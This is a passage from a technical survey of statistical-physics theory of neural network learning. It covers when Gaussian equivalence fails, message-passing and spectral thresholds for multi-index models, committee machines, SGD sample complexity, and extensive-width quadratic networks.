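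This formula is not fully proved, because the equations for w̄ and τ rest on a conjectured extension of the convex Gaussian min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data, and the Gaussian noise term assumes minimiser universality. The theory also requires a smooth loss, which excludes the absolute loss in the example. On real images of handwritten digits, the corrected formula still matched both the distribution of predictions and the test performance of a classifier separating 3 and 6 from 4 and 7. Assuming Gaussian predictions gave the wrong performance, and so did training on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the images.

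### Data with several classes

Images of different objects tend to form clusters, whereas a single Gaussian has only one cluster. In *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) found that if the labels are random signs unrelated to the inputs, then for any convex loss, a mixture of Gaussian clusters with equal covariances gives the same minimum training loss as one Gaussian with the same covariance. Real images passed through random features or a wavelet transform gave the same training loss curves.

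Least squares without a penalty removes the part of the label vector that lies in the d-dimensional space spanned by the columns of X. A random label vector keeps a fraction 1 − 1/α of its squared length, so with loss ½(y−t)² the training error is ½(1 − 1/α) for any inputs of full rank. For the same reason, the mean squared residual for a noisy linear teacher is σ²(1 − 1/α). In this setting, we therefore can't tell from matching training errors whether the data resemble a Gaussian.

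Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, used the replica method to study labels that a teacher generates from one projection of clustered inputs. If the teacher's direction is unrelated to the cluster means and the loss and label rule are symmetric, the means affect neither the training error nor the test error. If the clusters also share one covariance, a single Gaussian gives both errors correctly. With a randomly chosen teacher, the Gaussian theory matched ridge and logistic regression on random features of three image collections. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, the training error still matched but the test error did not. Pesce and colleagues attribute this mismatch to clusters with unequal covariances.

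Real class labels are closely related to the cluster means. Pesce and colleagues derived a formula for the test error of ridge regression on two clusters with means ±μ/d and the usual noise of variance 1/d per entry. With α = 2, σ² = ρ = λ = 1, a teacher parallel to μ, and cluster centres four standard deviations apart, their formula gives a squared test error of 1.30. Replacing the mixture with a Gaussian that has the covariance of a single cluster gives 1.41.

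In this example, the Gaussian replacement fails because it uses the wrong covariance. The formula is exactly the one for a single Gaussian whose covariance includes the spread between the two means, which makes the variance along μ five times larger. With squared loss, correcting the covariance is enough. For logistic regression, Pesce and colleagues also found that the replacement fails when the teacher is aligned with the means. Increasing the variance does not fix this in general, because the predictions have two peaks.

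The natural remedy is to use one Gaussian per class, each with that class's mean and covariance. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) establishes this for several learning tasks, including some with random features and with images from generative networks. The result assumes that projections of the data are Gaussian within each class, for all the weight vectors that training might choose. Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, object that one cannot check this condition from the data distribution. They studied a model in which one can:

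x = Σₖ (y·mₖ + eₖ)vₖ.

Here y = ±1 is the class, the vₖ are fixed directions and the eₖ are independent noise variables of variance 1. Only a fixed number of the mₖ differ from zero, and the corresponding factors are called *informative*. Mai and Liao proved that, with a smooth convex loss and a ridge penalty, the classification errors match those for the Gaussian mixture if and only if the noise in every informative factor is Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the other factors.

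An informative factor with m = √2, as in their simulations, and noise e = ±1 always has the same sign as y, so it determines the class perfectly. With Gaussian e, the sign would be wrong 7.9 percent of the time. A trained classifier adds its own noise. If its prediction is the factor plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, it misclassifies 4.2 percent of inputs, against 8.8 percent for the Gaussian copy. With standard deviation 1, it misclassifies 17.4 percent, against 15.9 percent for the Gaussian copy. The Gaussian copy can therefore overestimate or underestimate the error.

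Unlike in regression, a classifier trained with squared loss has different errors on real and Gaussian test data, even though its weights are asymptotically the same whether the training data are real or Gaussian. The classifier also cannot adapt to the non-Gaussian factor. With n = 800, d = 200 and one random-sign factor, logistic loss beat squared loss even with the best ridge penalty for squared loss. On the matching Gaussian mixture, where squared loss is known to be optimal, logistic loss did not beat it.

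### Random scales and heavy tails

Suppose each input is x = s·g, where g is Gaussian and s is a random positive number that differs between examples, as brightness does between photographs. The average covariance does not show how much s varies. According to Mai and Liao, El Karoui showed that the error of ridge-regularised regression on such data depends on the distribution of s but not on that of the entries of g. The Gaussian replacement therefore gives the wrong answer even for squared loss, unlike in the two-peaked example. The squared length of x is close to s² instead of a constant, so the data violate the concentration assumption behind Yaakoubi and colleagues' result.

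Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, derived the fixed-point equations with the replica method. They have the same form as the three-number equations for trained models, with an additional average over s. For least squares without a penalty they simplify to

α · E[s²v/(1 + s²v)] = 1,

and the squared error per weight is σ²v. A constant scale s = 1 gives back σ²/(α−1). Now let s² be 0.2 for half of the examples and 1.8 for the other half, so that half the inputs are three times as long as the rest and the covariance is unchanged. At α = 2, the error rises from σ² to 1.67σ². Short inputs carry little signal but their labels have as much noise as the others, so they contribute less than the long inputs gain. At α = 20 the discrepancy is only about 3 percent.

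Heavy-tailed inputs can also change how fast the error falls. If the density of s falls like s^(−2a−1), the inputs have finite variance only for a > 1. Adomaityte and colleagues studied ridge regression with label noise of finite variance and found that, for large α, the error falls like 1/α when a > 1, with a constant that depends on the inputs only through their variance. When a < 1, the inputs have no covariance for a Gaussian copy to match, and the error falls faster, like α^(−1/a). Cauchy-distributed inputs have a = 1/2, so the error falls like 1/α². The faster rate comes from occasional enormous inputs, which make the noise in their labels negligible and so determine the weights precisely.

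### When n and p grow like d²

The mechanisms so far all start from non-Gaussian inputs, but the Gaussian replacement can also fail when the inputs are Gaussian. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found this in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, for random features when the number of samples n and the number of features p both grow like d². At this scale the model can learn quadratic functions, so the quadratic part of each feature no longer acts like noise.

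Their simplest example is regression on all products of two input coordinates. Let x̃ = √d·x be the input rescaled to unit variance. The model is

(x̃ᵀBx̃ − tr B)/√2,

where the weights form a symmetric d × d matrix B. In the basis of the eigenvectors of B, this is a sum of terms bₗ(Gₗ² − 1)/√2, where the bₗ are the eigenvalues and the Gₗ are independent standard Gaussians. If the squares of the eigenvalues add up to 1, the sum has mean 0, variance 1 and fourth moment 3 + 12Σₗbₗ⁴. A Gaussian has fourth moment 3.

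Two teachers with the same variance can have very different label distributions. If all eigenvalues of the teacher's matrix are ±1/√d, the fourth moment is 3 + 12/d and the labels become Gaussian as d grows. If the teacher depends on a single direction, its matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1, the fourth moment is 15, and the label is a shifted and rescaled chi-squared variable, (G² − 1)/√2.

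Ridge regression recovers a multiple c of the teacher's matrix plus an error whose largest eigenvalue vanishes. For the single-direction teacher, the prediction on a new input is therefore

c(G² − 1)/√2 + τG′,

where G′ is an independent standard Gaussian. The Gaussian replacement turns the first term into c times a Gaussian. This leaves the squared error unchanged but not the signs, since (G² − 1)/√2 is positive for 32 percent of inputs and a centred Gaussian for 50 percent.

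Wen and colleagues then tested ReLU random features with d = 50 and n = d²/2. One teacher was a cubic polynomial of a single projection, and the other was a cubic polynomial of all the coordinates with random coefficients. The Gaussian replacement predicts the same errors for both teachers. They trained with either the squared loss or the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yt), and measured test loss as either the squared error or the fraction of wrong signs.

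| Training loss | Test loss | Gaussian prediction, random polynomial | Gaussian prediction, single projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared | squared | correct | correct |
| squared | wrong signs | correct | wrong |
| hinge | squared | correct | wrong |
| hinge | wrong signs | correct | wrong |

The repair is to leave the teacher's projection as it is and replace only the rest. Let u be the teacher's direction with length 1, let s = ⟨u, x̃⟩, and let bⱼ = ⟨cⱼ, u⟩/√d be the share of that direction in hidden unit j. In the *conditional Gaussian equivalent* model, feature j is

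κ₀ + κ₁bⱼs + h₂bⱼ²(s² − 1)/√2 + a Gaussian part independent of s,

where h₂ is the activation's quadratic Hermite coefficient, as before. Each bⱼ² is only about 1/d, so the quadratic term looks negligible. Over all p features, however, the coefficients h₂bⱼ² form a vector of length about h₂√(3p)/d. This vanishes when p is proportional to d but stays of order one when p is proportional to d², and the last layer can then use it. If the label depends on several directions, the model keeps all the products of the corresponding projections.

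This model predicted the right error for all four combinations of losses. It also correctly predicted the point at which random features can fit every training label in binary classification, which the plain Gaussian model got wrong. Wen and colleagues proved that training errors agree with those of the conditional model, and that test errors do too under further conditions. The theorems require a smooth convex loss and a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient κ₁ shrinks slowly as d grows, so they do not cover the ReLU activation and hinge loss used in the simulations. If n and p grow like a higher power of d, the conditional model must also include higher powers of the projections.

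### Features after one large gradient step

Random features also stop behaving like Gaussians once the first layer has learned something. A single gradient step shows how. Take a two-layer network whose last-layer weights θⱼ are ±1/√p and whose initial output is zero. One step on the squared loss adds to the first-layer weights cⱼ a multiple of

θⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ f′(⟨cⱼ, xᵢ⟩)xᵢ.

Splitting the derivative f′ into its average κ₁ and a remainder separates two effects. The remainder moves each unit in its own, nearly random direction, which only changes the random part of the first layer. The average moves all units along one shared direction, t = Xᵀy/n, and so adds a rank-one matrix to the first layer. If the step is large enough, this matrix produces a *spike* above the bulk of the first layer's singular values.

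The vector t is the linear estimate of w⋆ from the section on GAMP. That estimate is useless for phase retrieval, so this step learns nothing there.

For a new input, unit j computes f(uⱼ + βⱼs), where uⱼ is its random projection, s is the projection on t scaled to variance 1, and βⱼ is proportional to the step size. Averaging over uⱼ with s fixed gives κ₀ + κ₁βⱼs + h₂βⱼ²s²/√2 + …. As in the quadratic regime, the s² term matters only if √p·βⱼ² does not vanish. In the proportional limit, a small step gives βⱼ of order 1/√d, so the s² term is negligible and Gaussian equivalence still holds. A step √d times larger makes βⱼ of order one, so the features contain nonlinear functions of s.

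*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyses both step sizes. After the small step, the trained features improve on the random ones but cannot beat the best linear model. After the large step, they can beat it for some teachers. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single large step with a number of samples proportional to d learns only one direction of the teacher.

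The corrected model again conditions on s. If the last layer is trained on a fresh data set, t is independent of that data. For each value of s, the three coefficients of Gaussian equivalence are then those of the shifted activation f(· + βⱼs). For ReLU with βⱼ = 1, the constant κ₀ is 0.01 at s = −2, 0.40 at s = 0 and 2.01 at s = 2, so the mean of the features is a nonlinear function of s. Their covariance also changes with s, so the mean and variance of the prediction in the formula of Yaakoubi and colleagues both depend on s. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Feature Learning in Two-Layer Networks after One Gradient-Step*, calculated the test error of such a spiked random features model and found that it closely follows the learning curves of the actual network.

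| Mechanism | When the single-Gaussian prediction fails | Known repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters aligned with the labels | loss other than squared, or a covariance that omits the spread between the means | one Gaussian per class |
| Clusters with unequal covariances | test error, even when the training error agrees | one Gaussian per cluster |
| Non-Gaussian informative directions | training or test loss other than squared | keep the true distribution of those directions (Mai and Liao; more generally Yaakoubi and colleagues, partly conjectural) |
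| Random scale of each input | any loss, including squared; the gap closes for large α if the variance is finite | average the equations over the scale (Adomaityte and colleagues) |
| n and p of order d² | the label depends on a few projections and either loss is not squared | conditional Gaussian model (Wen and colleagues) |
| Large gradient step on the first layer | √p·βⱼ² does not vanish | condition on the projection along the spike |

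## Networks with a fixed number of hidden units

A network that keeps training its first layer has to find all the directions of the teacher, whereas one large gradient step finds a single direction. The simplest setting for this is a multi-index model with a fixed number k of hidden units, where the student is given the rule that turns the projections z = (z₁, …, zₖ) into a label. Below, the teacher's weights are independent standard Gaussians, except in one example where they are ±1.

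### Overlaps as matrices

GAMP now estimates k weights for every input coordinate. Its prediction ω for an example is a vector of k numbers, its uncertainty about z is a k × k covariance matrix V, and the output function is

g(y, ω, V) = V⁻¹(E[z | y] − ω).

The overlap is the k × k matrix Q = ŵᵀw⋆/d, where ŵ and w⋆ have one column per hidden unit. State evolution keeps its two steps, with matrices in place of numbers:

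1. R = α · E[g gᵀ], where ω = √Q ξ, the label comes from z = √Q ξ + √(I−Q) U, and ξ and U are independent vectors of k standard Gaussians.
2. The new Q is R(I + R)⁻¹.

Earlier theorems on AMP with several columns prove this recursion for any fixed number of steps. Each entry of Q measures how well one student unit matches one teacher unit, and the diagonal entries compare units with the same index. If a student with two units knows the sum of the two teacher weight vectors exactly and nothing else, its best estimate of either vector is half the sum, and all four entries of Q equal 1/2. If it knows both vectors, Q is the identity.

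### The committee machine

Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, solved this recursion for

y = sign(sign(z₁) + … + sign(zₖ)),

a two-layer network in which the hidden units vote with equal weight. With two units, the label is +1 if both projections are positive, −1 if both are negative and 0 if they disagree.

Swapping z₁ and z₂ does not change the label, so the data give no information, on average, about the sign of z₁ − z₂, just as a phase retrieval label gives none about the sign of z. GAMP gains information about the sum z₁ + z₂ from its first step at any α, but the overlap along the difference stays at zero until α is large enough to make zero an unstable fixed point. At that point the hidden units *specialise*, meaning that each student unit starts to resemble one teacher unit more than the other.

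For two hidden units with Gaussian weights, specialisation sets in continuously at α ≈ 2.04, and the error then falls quickly. With weights ±1, GAMP specialises at α ≈ 1.58 and learns the teacher perfectly from α ≈ 1.99. The Bayes-optimal student learns it perfectly from α ≈ 1.54, so the interval between 1.54 and 1.99 is a hard phase. Averages over 10 runs of GAMP with d = 10,000 agreed closely with state evolution.

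Aubin and colleagues proved the formula behind the Bayes-optimal error under a technical assumption that they left unproved. The thresholds come from solving the equations numerically.

The gap widens as k grows. Learning k·d weights takes α of order k, so Aubin and colleagues let k grow after d and measured the amount of data by α/k. They report half the mean squared error of the predicted label, which for labels ±1 is the chance that a student drawn at random from the posterior misclassifies a new input. Before specialisation, this error levels off at arccos(2/π)/π ≈ 0.28 because the student has learned only the sum of the projections. Predicting with the sign of that sum would misclassify about 21 percent of inputs. At α ≈ 7.65k, the optimal error drops abruptly, and it then decays like 1.25k/α. GAMP's error stays at 0.28 for every α of order k, and they concluded that GAMP does not reach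 the optimum until α is at least of order k². These results for large k assume that all hidden units play equivalent roles, and they rest on a non-rigorous expansion.

Whether the gap is this wide depends on the activation. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* treats labels of the form (σ(z₁) + … + σ(zₖ))/√k plus noise. To a student trying to learn one unit, the other k − 1 units look like Gaussian noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio for that unit is only about 1/k. The exponent in the title is the smallest whole number β for which σ(z)ᵝ is correlated with z² − 1:

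- For even activations, the paper proves that GAMP specialises at α of order kᵝ. With σ(z) = z² − 1 we have β = 1, so order k is enough. With σ(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3 we have β = 2, and GAMP needs order k².
- For other activations, a non-rigorous calculation gives order k if β = 1, as for ReLU, and more than any α of smaller order than k^(3/2) if β > 1, as for tanh.

By the same non-rigorous calculation, the Bayes-optimal student specialises at α of order k for any nonlinear activation.

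### When a zero overlap starts to grow

Specialisation is one case of the general question of when a student with no information starts to learn a direction. In *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024) answered this question for first-order methods by studying the matrix recursion near Q = 0.

At Q = 0 the prediction is ω = 0, and the output function is E[z | y]. If this average is nonzero for some labels, the first step already gives a positive overlap. If it is zero for every label, Q = 0 is a fixed point, and its stability depends on the next order. For a small ω,

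g ≈ G(y)ω, with G(y) = E[zzᵀ | y] − I.

Since ω has covariance Q, one step sends a small Q to αF(Q), where

F(Q) = E[G(y) Q G(y)].

A small overlap grows if α times the largest eigenvalue of the linear map F exceeds 1, so the threshold α_c is the reciprocal of that eigenvalue. With one hidden unit, this is the condition already derived for GAMP. With several units, a direction can also be learnable because the label carries information about the correlation between two projections, even if it carries none about the size of either one.

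This gives three classes of directions:

- *Trivial* directions are those along which E[z | y] is nonzero. GAMP recovers them in one iteration at any α > 0. Troiani and colleagues proved this.
- *Easy* directions are those in which a small overlap grows once α is large enough. Troiani and colleagues proved that GAMP recovers them above the threshold if it starts with any fixed amount of side information about the weights, however small, and that below α_c the side information does not grow.
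- *Hard* directions are those for which zero overlap is stable at every α. First-order methods learn nothing about them from a number of samples proportional to d, unless other directions help.

For easy directions, Troiani and colleagues conjectured that a random start is enough and that GAMP escapes in about log d steps. *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval* later established sharp recovery thresholds from a random start for phase retrieval, a one-unit problem, but lists the multi-index case as open.

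### Parities, products and unlocking

Take y = sign(z₁z₂), the parity of two signs. Each label leaves the size of z₁ unchanged, so E[z₁² | y] = 1, and the diagonal of G is zero. The label does determine whether the two signs agree, so

E[z₁z₂ | y] = y · E|z₁| · E|z₂| = 2y/π.

The matrix G(y) is 2y/π times the matrix that swaps the two coordinates. F therefore multiplies the identity by (2/π)², and no other matrix grows faster under F, so α_c = π²/4 ≈ 2.47. In simulations with d = 500, averaged over 72 runs, the overlap became positive near this value.

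With three signs, y = sign(z₁z₂z₃), any two of them are still equally likely to agree or disagree once the label is known. Every entry of G is zero, and all three directions are hard. (Gaussian elimination still solves the noiseless version.)

Products without the sign function are easier, because a large value of |z₁z₂z₃| suggests that each factor is large, which makes the diagonal of G nonzero. Troiani and colleagues give thresholds of 0.594, 3.725 and 4.912 for products of two, three and four projections, and find that the threshold grows roughly like k^1.2.

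Learning one direction can turn a hard one into an easy one. In

y = z₁² + sign(z₁z₂z₃),

the second term alone is a hard parity, but the first reveals the size of z₁. GAMP recovers the first direction at α ≈ 0.575, slightly above the 0.5 that z₁² would need without the extra ±1. A student who knows z₁ can subtract z₁² from the label and multiply what is left by the sign of z₁, which leaves sign(z₂z₃). This is the two-way parity, and GAMP learns the other two directions at its threshold, π²/4. Between the two thresholds, the test error sits on a plateau.

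Chaining such terms can produce any number of plateaus. Troiani and colleagues call rules of this kind *grand staircase* functions when the process eventually reaches every direction. They proved that for large enough α, GAMP with arbitrarily small side information recovers all the directions that the process reaches. The committee machine follows the same pattern. With three hidden units and the label sign(z₁) + sign(z₂) + sign(z₃), GAMP learns the sum at any α and the remaining directions only at α ≈ 4.3.

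### What online gradient descent needs

Online SGD, which uses each example once, can need far more data than GAMP. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, showed that the number of examples it needs depends on the *information exponent*. With one hidden unit and the squared loss, this is the degree ℓ of the first non-constant term in the Hermite expansion of the label function. The exponent is 1 for tanh(z) and 4 for z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

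A rough calculation gives the number of examples that SGD needs. The cosine m between the student's and the teacher's weights starts at about 1/√d. Suppose that each example moves m by a random amount of order s and a systematic amount of order s·m^(ℓ−1). After n examples, the random part is about s√n, which must stay below 1/√d, and the systematic part is about n·s·m^(ℓ−1), which must reach the size of m. Together these conditions require n of order d^(ℓ−1) when ℓ is at least 3. For ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 2, order d is enough, up to logarithmic factors. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that, except in the simplest tasks, SGD uses almost all its data in this initial search and converges rapidly afterwards.

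The information exponent describes only one algorithm, and applying a function to the labels before training can lower it. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) defined the *generative exponent* κ as the lowest value that any such function achieves. They proved that when κ exceeds 2, low-degree polynomials and algorithms that access the data only through noisy averages (statistical queries) need at least order d^(κ/2) samples. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian and colleagues extended the exponent to several hidden units by allowing directions already found to help find the next.

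The trivial directions of Troiani and colleagues correspond to κ = 1, the easy ones to κ = 2 and the hard ones to κ > 2. The table compares the two exponents without logarithmic factors. For the parities, it uses the versions of the exponents for several hidden units.

| Label | Information exponent | Online SGD samples | Generative exponent | GAMP learns at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) | 1 | d | 1 | any α |
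| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 1 | any α |
| z² | 2 | d | 2 | α > 0.5 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 2 | some finite α |
| sign(z₁z₂) | 2 | d | 2 | α > 2.47 |
| sign(z₁z₂z₃) | 3 | d² | 3 | no fixed α |

Reusing examples removes much of SGD's disadvantage. Each example leaves a trace in the weights that makes its second gradient a nonlinear function of its label, so gradient descent applies the helpful transformation by itself. Troiani and colleagues report an earlier proof that two full-batch steps on a two-layer network recover the trivial directions with a number of samples proportional to d, as long as polynomial transformations are enough. For easy directions, existing results for algorithms that reuse data require d times a power of log d samples. Whether plain gradient descent succeeds at a fixed α just above α_c is an open question.

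Apart from parities, rules with a generative exponent above 2 depend on exact cancellations, and a small change to the rule usually lowers the exponent to 2 or 1. For most rules, the practical question is therefore the value of α_c rather than the power of d.

### Spectral methods at the same threshold

The proofs for easy directions start from side information that a real student does not have. A spectral method can supply the first overlap instead. Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models*, derived one from GAMP itself. Near zero overlap, each GAMP step is a linear map, and repeating it amounts to computing a leading eigenvector. Writing Ω for the predictions and letting G act on each row through its label, a fixed point satisfies

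Ω = Xŵ − GΩ and ŵ = XᵀGΩ.

Solving the first equation for Ω and substituting gives an eigenvector equation for the dk × dk matrix

Σᵢ T(yᵢ) ⊗ xᵢxᵢᵀ, with T(y) = I − E[zzᵀ | y]⁻¹,

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of the k × k matrix T(yᵢ) by the whole matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ. This generalises the weighted sum used to start GAMP in phase retrieval, with a matrix as the weight of each example. The leading eigenvector has dk entries, which form a d × k estimate of the weights.

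State evolution predicts that the leading eigenvalue separates from the rest exactly at α_c. For sign(z₁z₂), a closely related matrix gives an estimate whose squared normalised overlap is 1 − π²/(4α), or about 0.51 at α = 5. Simulations with matrices built from 5000 samples or 5000 dimensions matched the predictions for the product z₁z₂ and for the average of four squared projections. The threshold for the average is α = 2.

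Defilippis and colleagues could prove the transition only when the matrices E[zzᵀ | y] share the same eigenvectors for all labels. The problem then splits into k separate problems with one hidden unit each. In the same case, *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models* (2025) reached the threshold by weighting each example with a single number.

Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo proved the general case in *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (August 2026). Above α_c, the leading eigenvector's overlap with the teacher's directions stays above zero, with no side information. They also proved that no other bounded weighting has a lower threshold, even with matrices larger than k × k. The proof was difficult because the blocks of the large matrix all reuse the same inputs and the weights T(yᵢ) generally do not commute.

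The theorem requires the eigenvalues of E[zzᵀ | y] to stay above a positive constant. The two-way parity satisfies this, since its eigenvalues are 1 ± 2/π, but noiseless phase retrieval does not, because y² can be arbitrarily small. Older results for one hidden unit cover phase retrieval. The theorem also guarantees only an overlap with the teacher's subspace, not recovery of every direction in it.

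### An autoencoder and a misleading test loss

Unlocking also occurs when there are no labels. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, studied inputs with two hidden directions. With the input rescaled to unit variance as before, each example is

x̃ = λu + S(νv + g),

where u and v are random directions of length one, g is Gaussian noise, and λ and ν are random numbers drawn anew for each example. The matrix S shrinks the direction v until its variance is 1, like that of the noise. The numbers λ and ν have mean zero and are uncorrelated, but they depend on each other. In the main example, λ is a standard Gaussian, and ν is −√2 when |λ| is below 0.674 and +√2 otherwise.

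The variance of x̃ is then 2 along u and 1 in every other direction, including v. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction of largest variance, finds u once α exceeds 1 but never finds v. But a student who has found u can estimate λ for each example. Averaging the inputs with weight λ² − 1 then gives a vector along v, because λ² and ν are correlated.

An AMP algorithm for this problem recovers both directions as soon as α exceeds 1, whereas PCA recovers only u above the same threshold. Conde Mendes and colleagues derived the AMP threshold from the stability of zero overlap, and the Bayes-optimal error from the replica method. Neither derivation is rigorous.

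A small neural network can find v as well. The *autoencoder* in the paper compresses an input to one number, t = ⟨w, x̃⟩, and reconstructs the input as σ(t)w, where σ is the activation. If w has length one, the squared reconstruction error is

‖x̃‖² + h(t), with h(t) = σ(t)² − 2tσ(t).

Training therefore minimizes the average of h over projections. A linear activation gives h(t) = −t², so the autoencoder is equivalent to PCA. For ReLU, h(t) = −max(0, t)², which has a cubic term in its Hermite expansion. Once gradient flow on the expected loss has built up an overlap with u, this cubic term and the correlation between λ² and ν together push the weights towards v. For tanh, h is even and so has no cubic term, and the autoencoder finds only u in this example. If λ³ is the first power of λ correlated with ν, the quartic term of h matters instead, and of these two activations only tanh has one.

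Conde Mendes and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches both directions in a time of order log d under these conditions. The theorem requires smooth activations, so it applies to a smooth approximation of ReLU, and it uses the expected loss, which assumes unlimited data. For finite α, they used the replica method to describe the minimum of the training loss. That calculation is not rigorous, and the loss is not convex, but its predictions agreed well with the results of training networks at d = 2000.

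Ranking these networks by reconstruction error gives the wrong order. Since h(t) = (σ(t) − t)² − t² is never below −t², the linear autoencoder with the same direction always has an equal or lower loss, on both training and test data. Conde Mendes and colleagues then used each trained autoencoder to predict the sign of ⟨v, x̃⟩. The linear one was no better than chance, while those with ReLU and with ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, were clearly better despite their higher test loss. ReLU also had a higher test loss than ELU but classified better when α was large enough, so choosing the activation by test loss would have meant choosing the worse classifier. However, the task was designed to depend on v, and the linear autoencoder would have the advantage on a task that depended on u.

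## Networks whose width grows with the input, and attention layers

When the number of hidden units k is fixed, the k × k overlap matrix summarizes what the student has learned. If k grows in proportion to d (*extensive width*), the matrix has order d² entries, and the theorems on AMP with a fixed number of columns no longer apply. Learning the teacher also requires more data, because it has kd weights, and a number of labels proportional to d cannot determine them.

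According to *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023), kernel methods are optimal when the number of samples n is proportional to the input dimension d. As with random features, the student learns only the linear part of the target, so with ReLU units and random output weights of mean zero, no learner can explain the remaining 27 percent of the label variance. This conclusion depends on a conjectured form of Gaussian equivalence. In experiments with on the order of d² samples, trained networks outperformed kernel methods, which learned only a quadratic approximation of the target.

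The natural sample ratio is therefore α₂ = n/d², and the question is what replaces the overlap matrix at this scale.

### A quadratic network as a linear model

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, answered it for a network whose hidden units square their projections,

y = (1/k) Σⱼ ⟨x, w⋆ⱼ⟩²,

with Gaussian weights and, optionally, noise inside each square. With x̃ = √d·x, the input rescaled to unit variance, the sum of squares is a single quadratic form, x̃ᵀS⋆x̃/d, where

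S⋆ = (1/k) Σⱼ w⋆ⱼw⋆ⱼᵀ

is a d × d matrix of rank at most k. Subtracting the mean label and rescaling gives

√d(y − 1) ≈ Tr[ZS⋆], with Z = (x̃x̃ᵀ − I)/√d.

The label is thus linear in S⋆, so learning the network amounts to fitting a generalised linear model whose unknowns form a matrix. A single number, the overlap Tr[ŜS⋆]/d, again determines the error. The student cannot identify individual hidden units, because rotating them among themselves leaves S⋆ unchanged.

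The "input" Z is far from Gaussian, since d numbers determine its d² entries. But, as in the quadratic model of Wen and colleagues, Tr[ZS] is approximately Gaussian if no eigenvalue of S dominates. Its variance here is 2Tr[S²]/d. This suggests replacing each Z with a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose off-diagonal entries have variance 1/d and whose diagonal entries have variance 2/d. The replacement would fail if the teacher S⋆ had one dominant eigenvalue, but its eigenvalues are all of order one.

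### A denoiser that shrinks eigenvalues

With Gaussian measurement matrices, GAMP proceeds as before, except that the input to its denoiser is a noisy matrix,

R = S⋆ + τG,

where G is a fresh symmetric Gaussian matrix. The distribution of S⋆ favours no direction, so the best estimate keeps the eigenvectors of R and changes only its eigenvalues. Maillard and colleagues took the optimal rule from earlier work on matrix denoising and called the resulting algorithm GAMP-RIE, after "rotationally invariant estimator". It moves each eigenvalue λ to

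λ − 2τ²h(λ), with h(λ) = ∫ ρ(t)/(λ − t) dt,

where ρ is the density of the eigenvalues of R and the integral is a principal value. Noise pushes eigenvalues apart, and h measures how hard the others push on the one at λ.

The rule gives the expected result in two simple cases. If S⋆ = 0, then ρ is a semicircle, h(λ) = λ/(2τ²), and the rule maps every eigenvalue to zero. If S⋆ is a symmetric Gaussian matrix with variance s² in the same units, the rule multiplies every eigenvalue by s²/(s² + τ²), which is the linear shrinkage familiar from regression with Gaussian weights.

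The denoiser acts on the whole matrix, so its state evolution is of the non-separable kind. If σ² is the noise variance of the rescaled label, the recursion is

τ²ₜ₊₁ = (σ² + 2F(τₜ²))/(4α₂), with F(τ²) = τ² − (4π²/3)τ⁴ ∫ ρ(λ)³ dλ.

Here F is the squared error Tr[(Ŝ − S⋆)²]/d after denoising. Without data, the best estimate is the identity matrix, with error d/k.

### How many samples recover the network

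Without noise, the recursion gives the number of samples needed for perfect recovery by the same kind of argument as in sparse regression. Suppose k < d and τ is small. The matrix S⋆ vanishes on a space of dimension d − k, and the denoiser can remove the part of the noise that acts within that space. This part is a fraction (1 − k/d)² of the total, so F ≈ [1 − (1 − k/d)²]τ². The noise then shrinks from step to step if

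n > kd − k²/2.

The right-hand side is the number of free parameters in S⋆, which equals the kd weights minus the roughly k²/2 parameters describing rotations of the hidden units that leave the labels unchanged. With d = 1000 and k = 500, the network has 500,000 weights, but 375,000 samples are enough. For k ≥ d the threshold is d²/2, roughly the number of distinct entries of a symmetric d × d matrix.

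For networks that are narrow compared with d, the formula gives an error that stays at the level of an uninformed guess until n = kd/2, then follows 4a(1 − a), with a = n/(kd), and reaches zero at n = kd. The threshold kd/2 agrees with the fixed-width thresholds from the previous section, α = 1/2 for one squared projection and α = 2 for the average of four.

Maillard and colleagues found a single fixed point in every setting they examined, so GAMP-RIE reaches the Bayes-optimal error and there is no sign of a hard phase. When they trained networks by gradient descent on noiseless labels, the test error was about twice the optimum, and averaging the predictions over many random initialisations brought it very close to the optimum. A random draw from the posterior would also have twice the optimal error, which suggests that gradient descent samples the weights that fit the data, though nobody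 has explained why it would.

### What the proofs cover

Maillard and colleagues derived the optimal error with the replica method and sketched a proof that depended on two conjectures, one of them the Gaussian replacement. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025) completed the proof in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, assuming that k/d tends to a limit other than 1 and adding a little Gaussian noise to each label.

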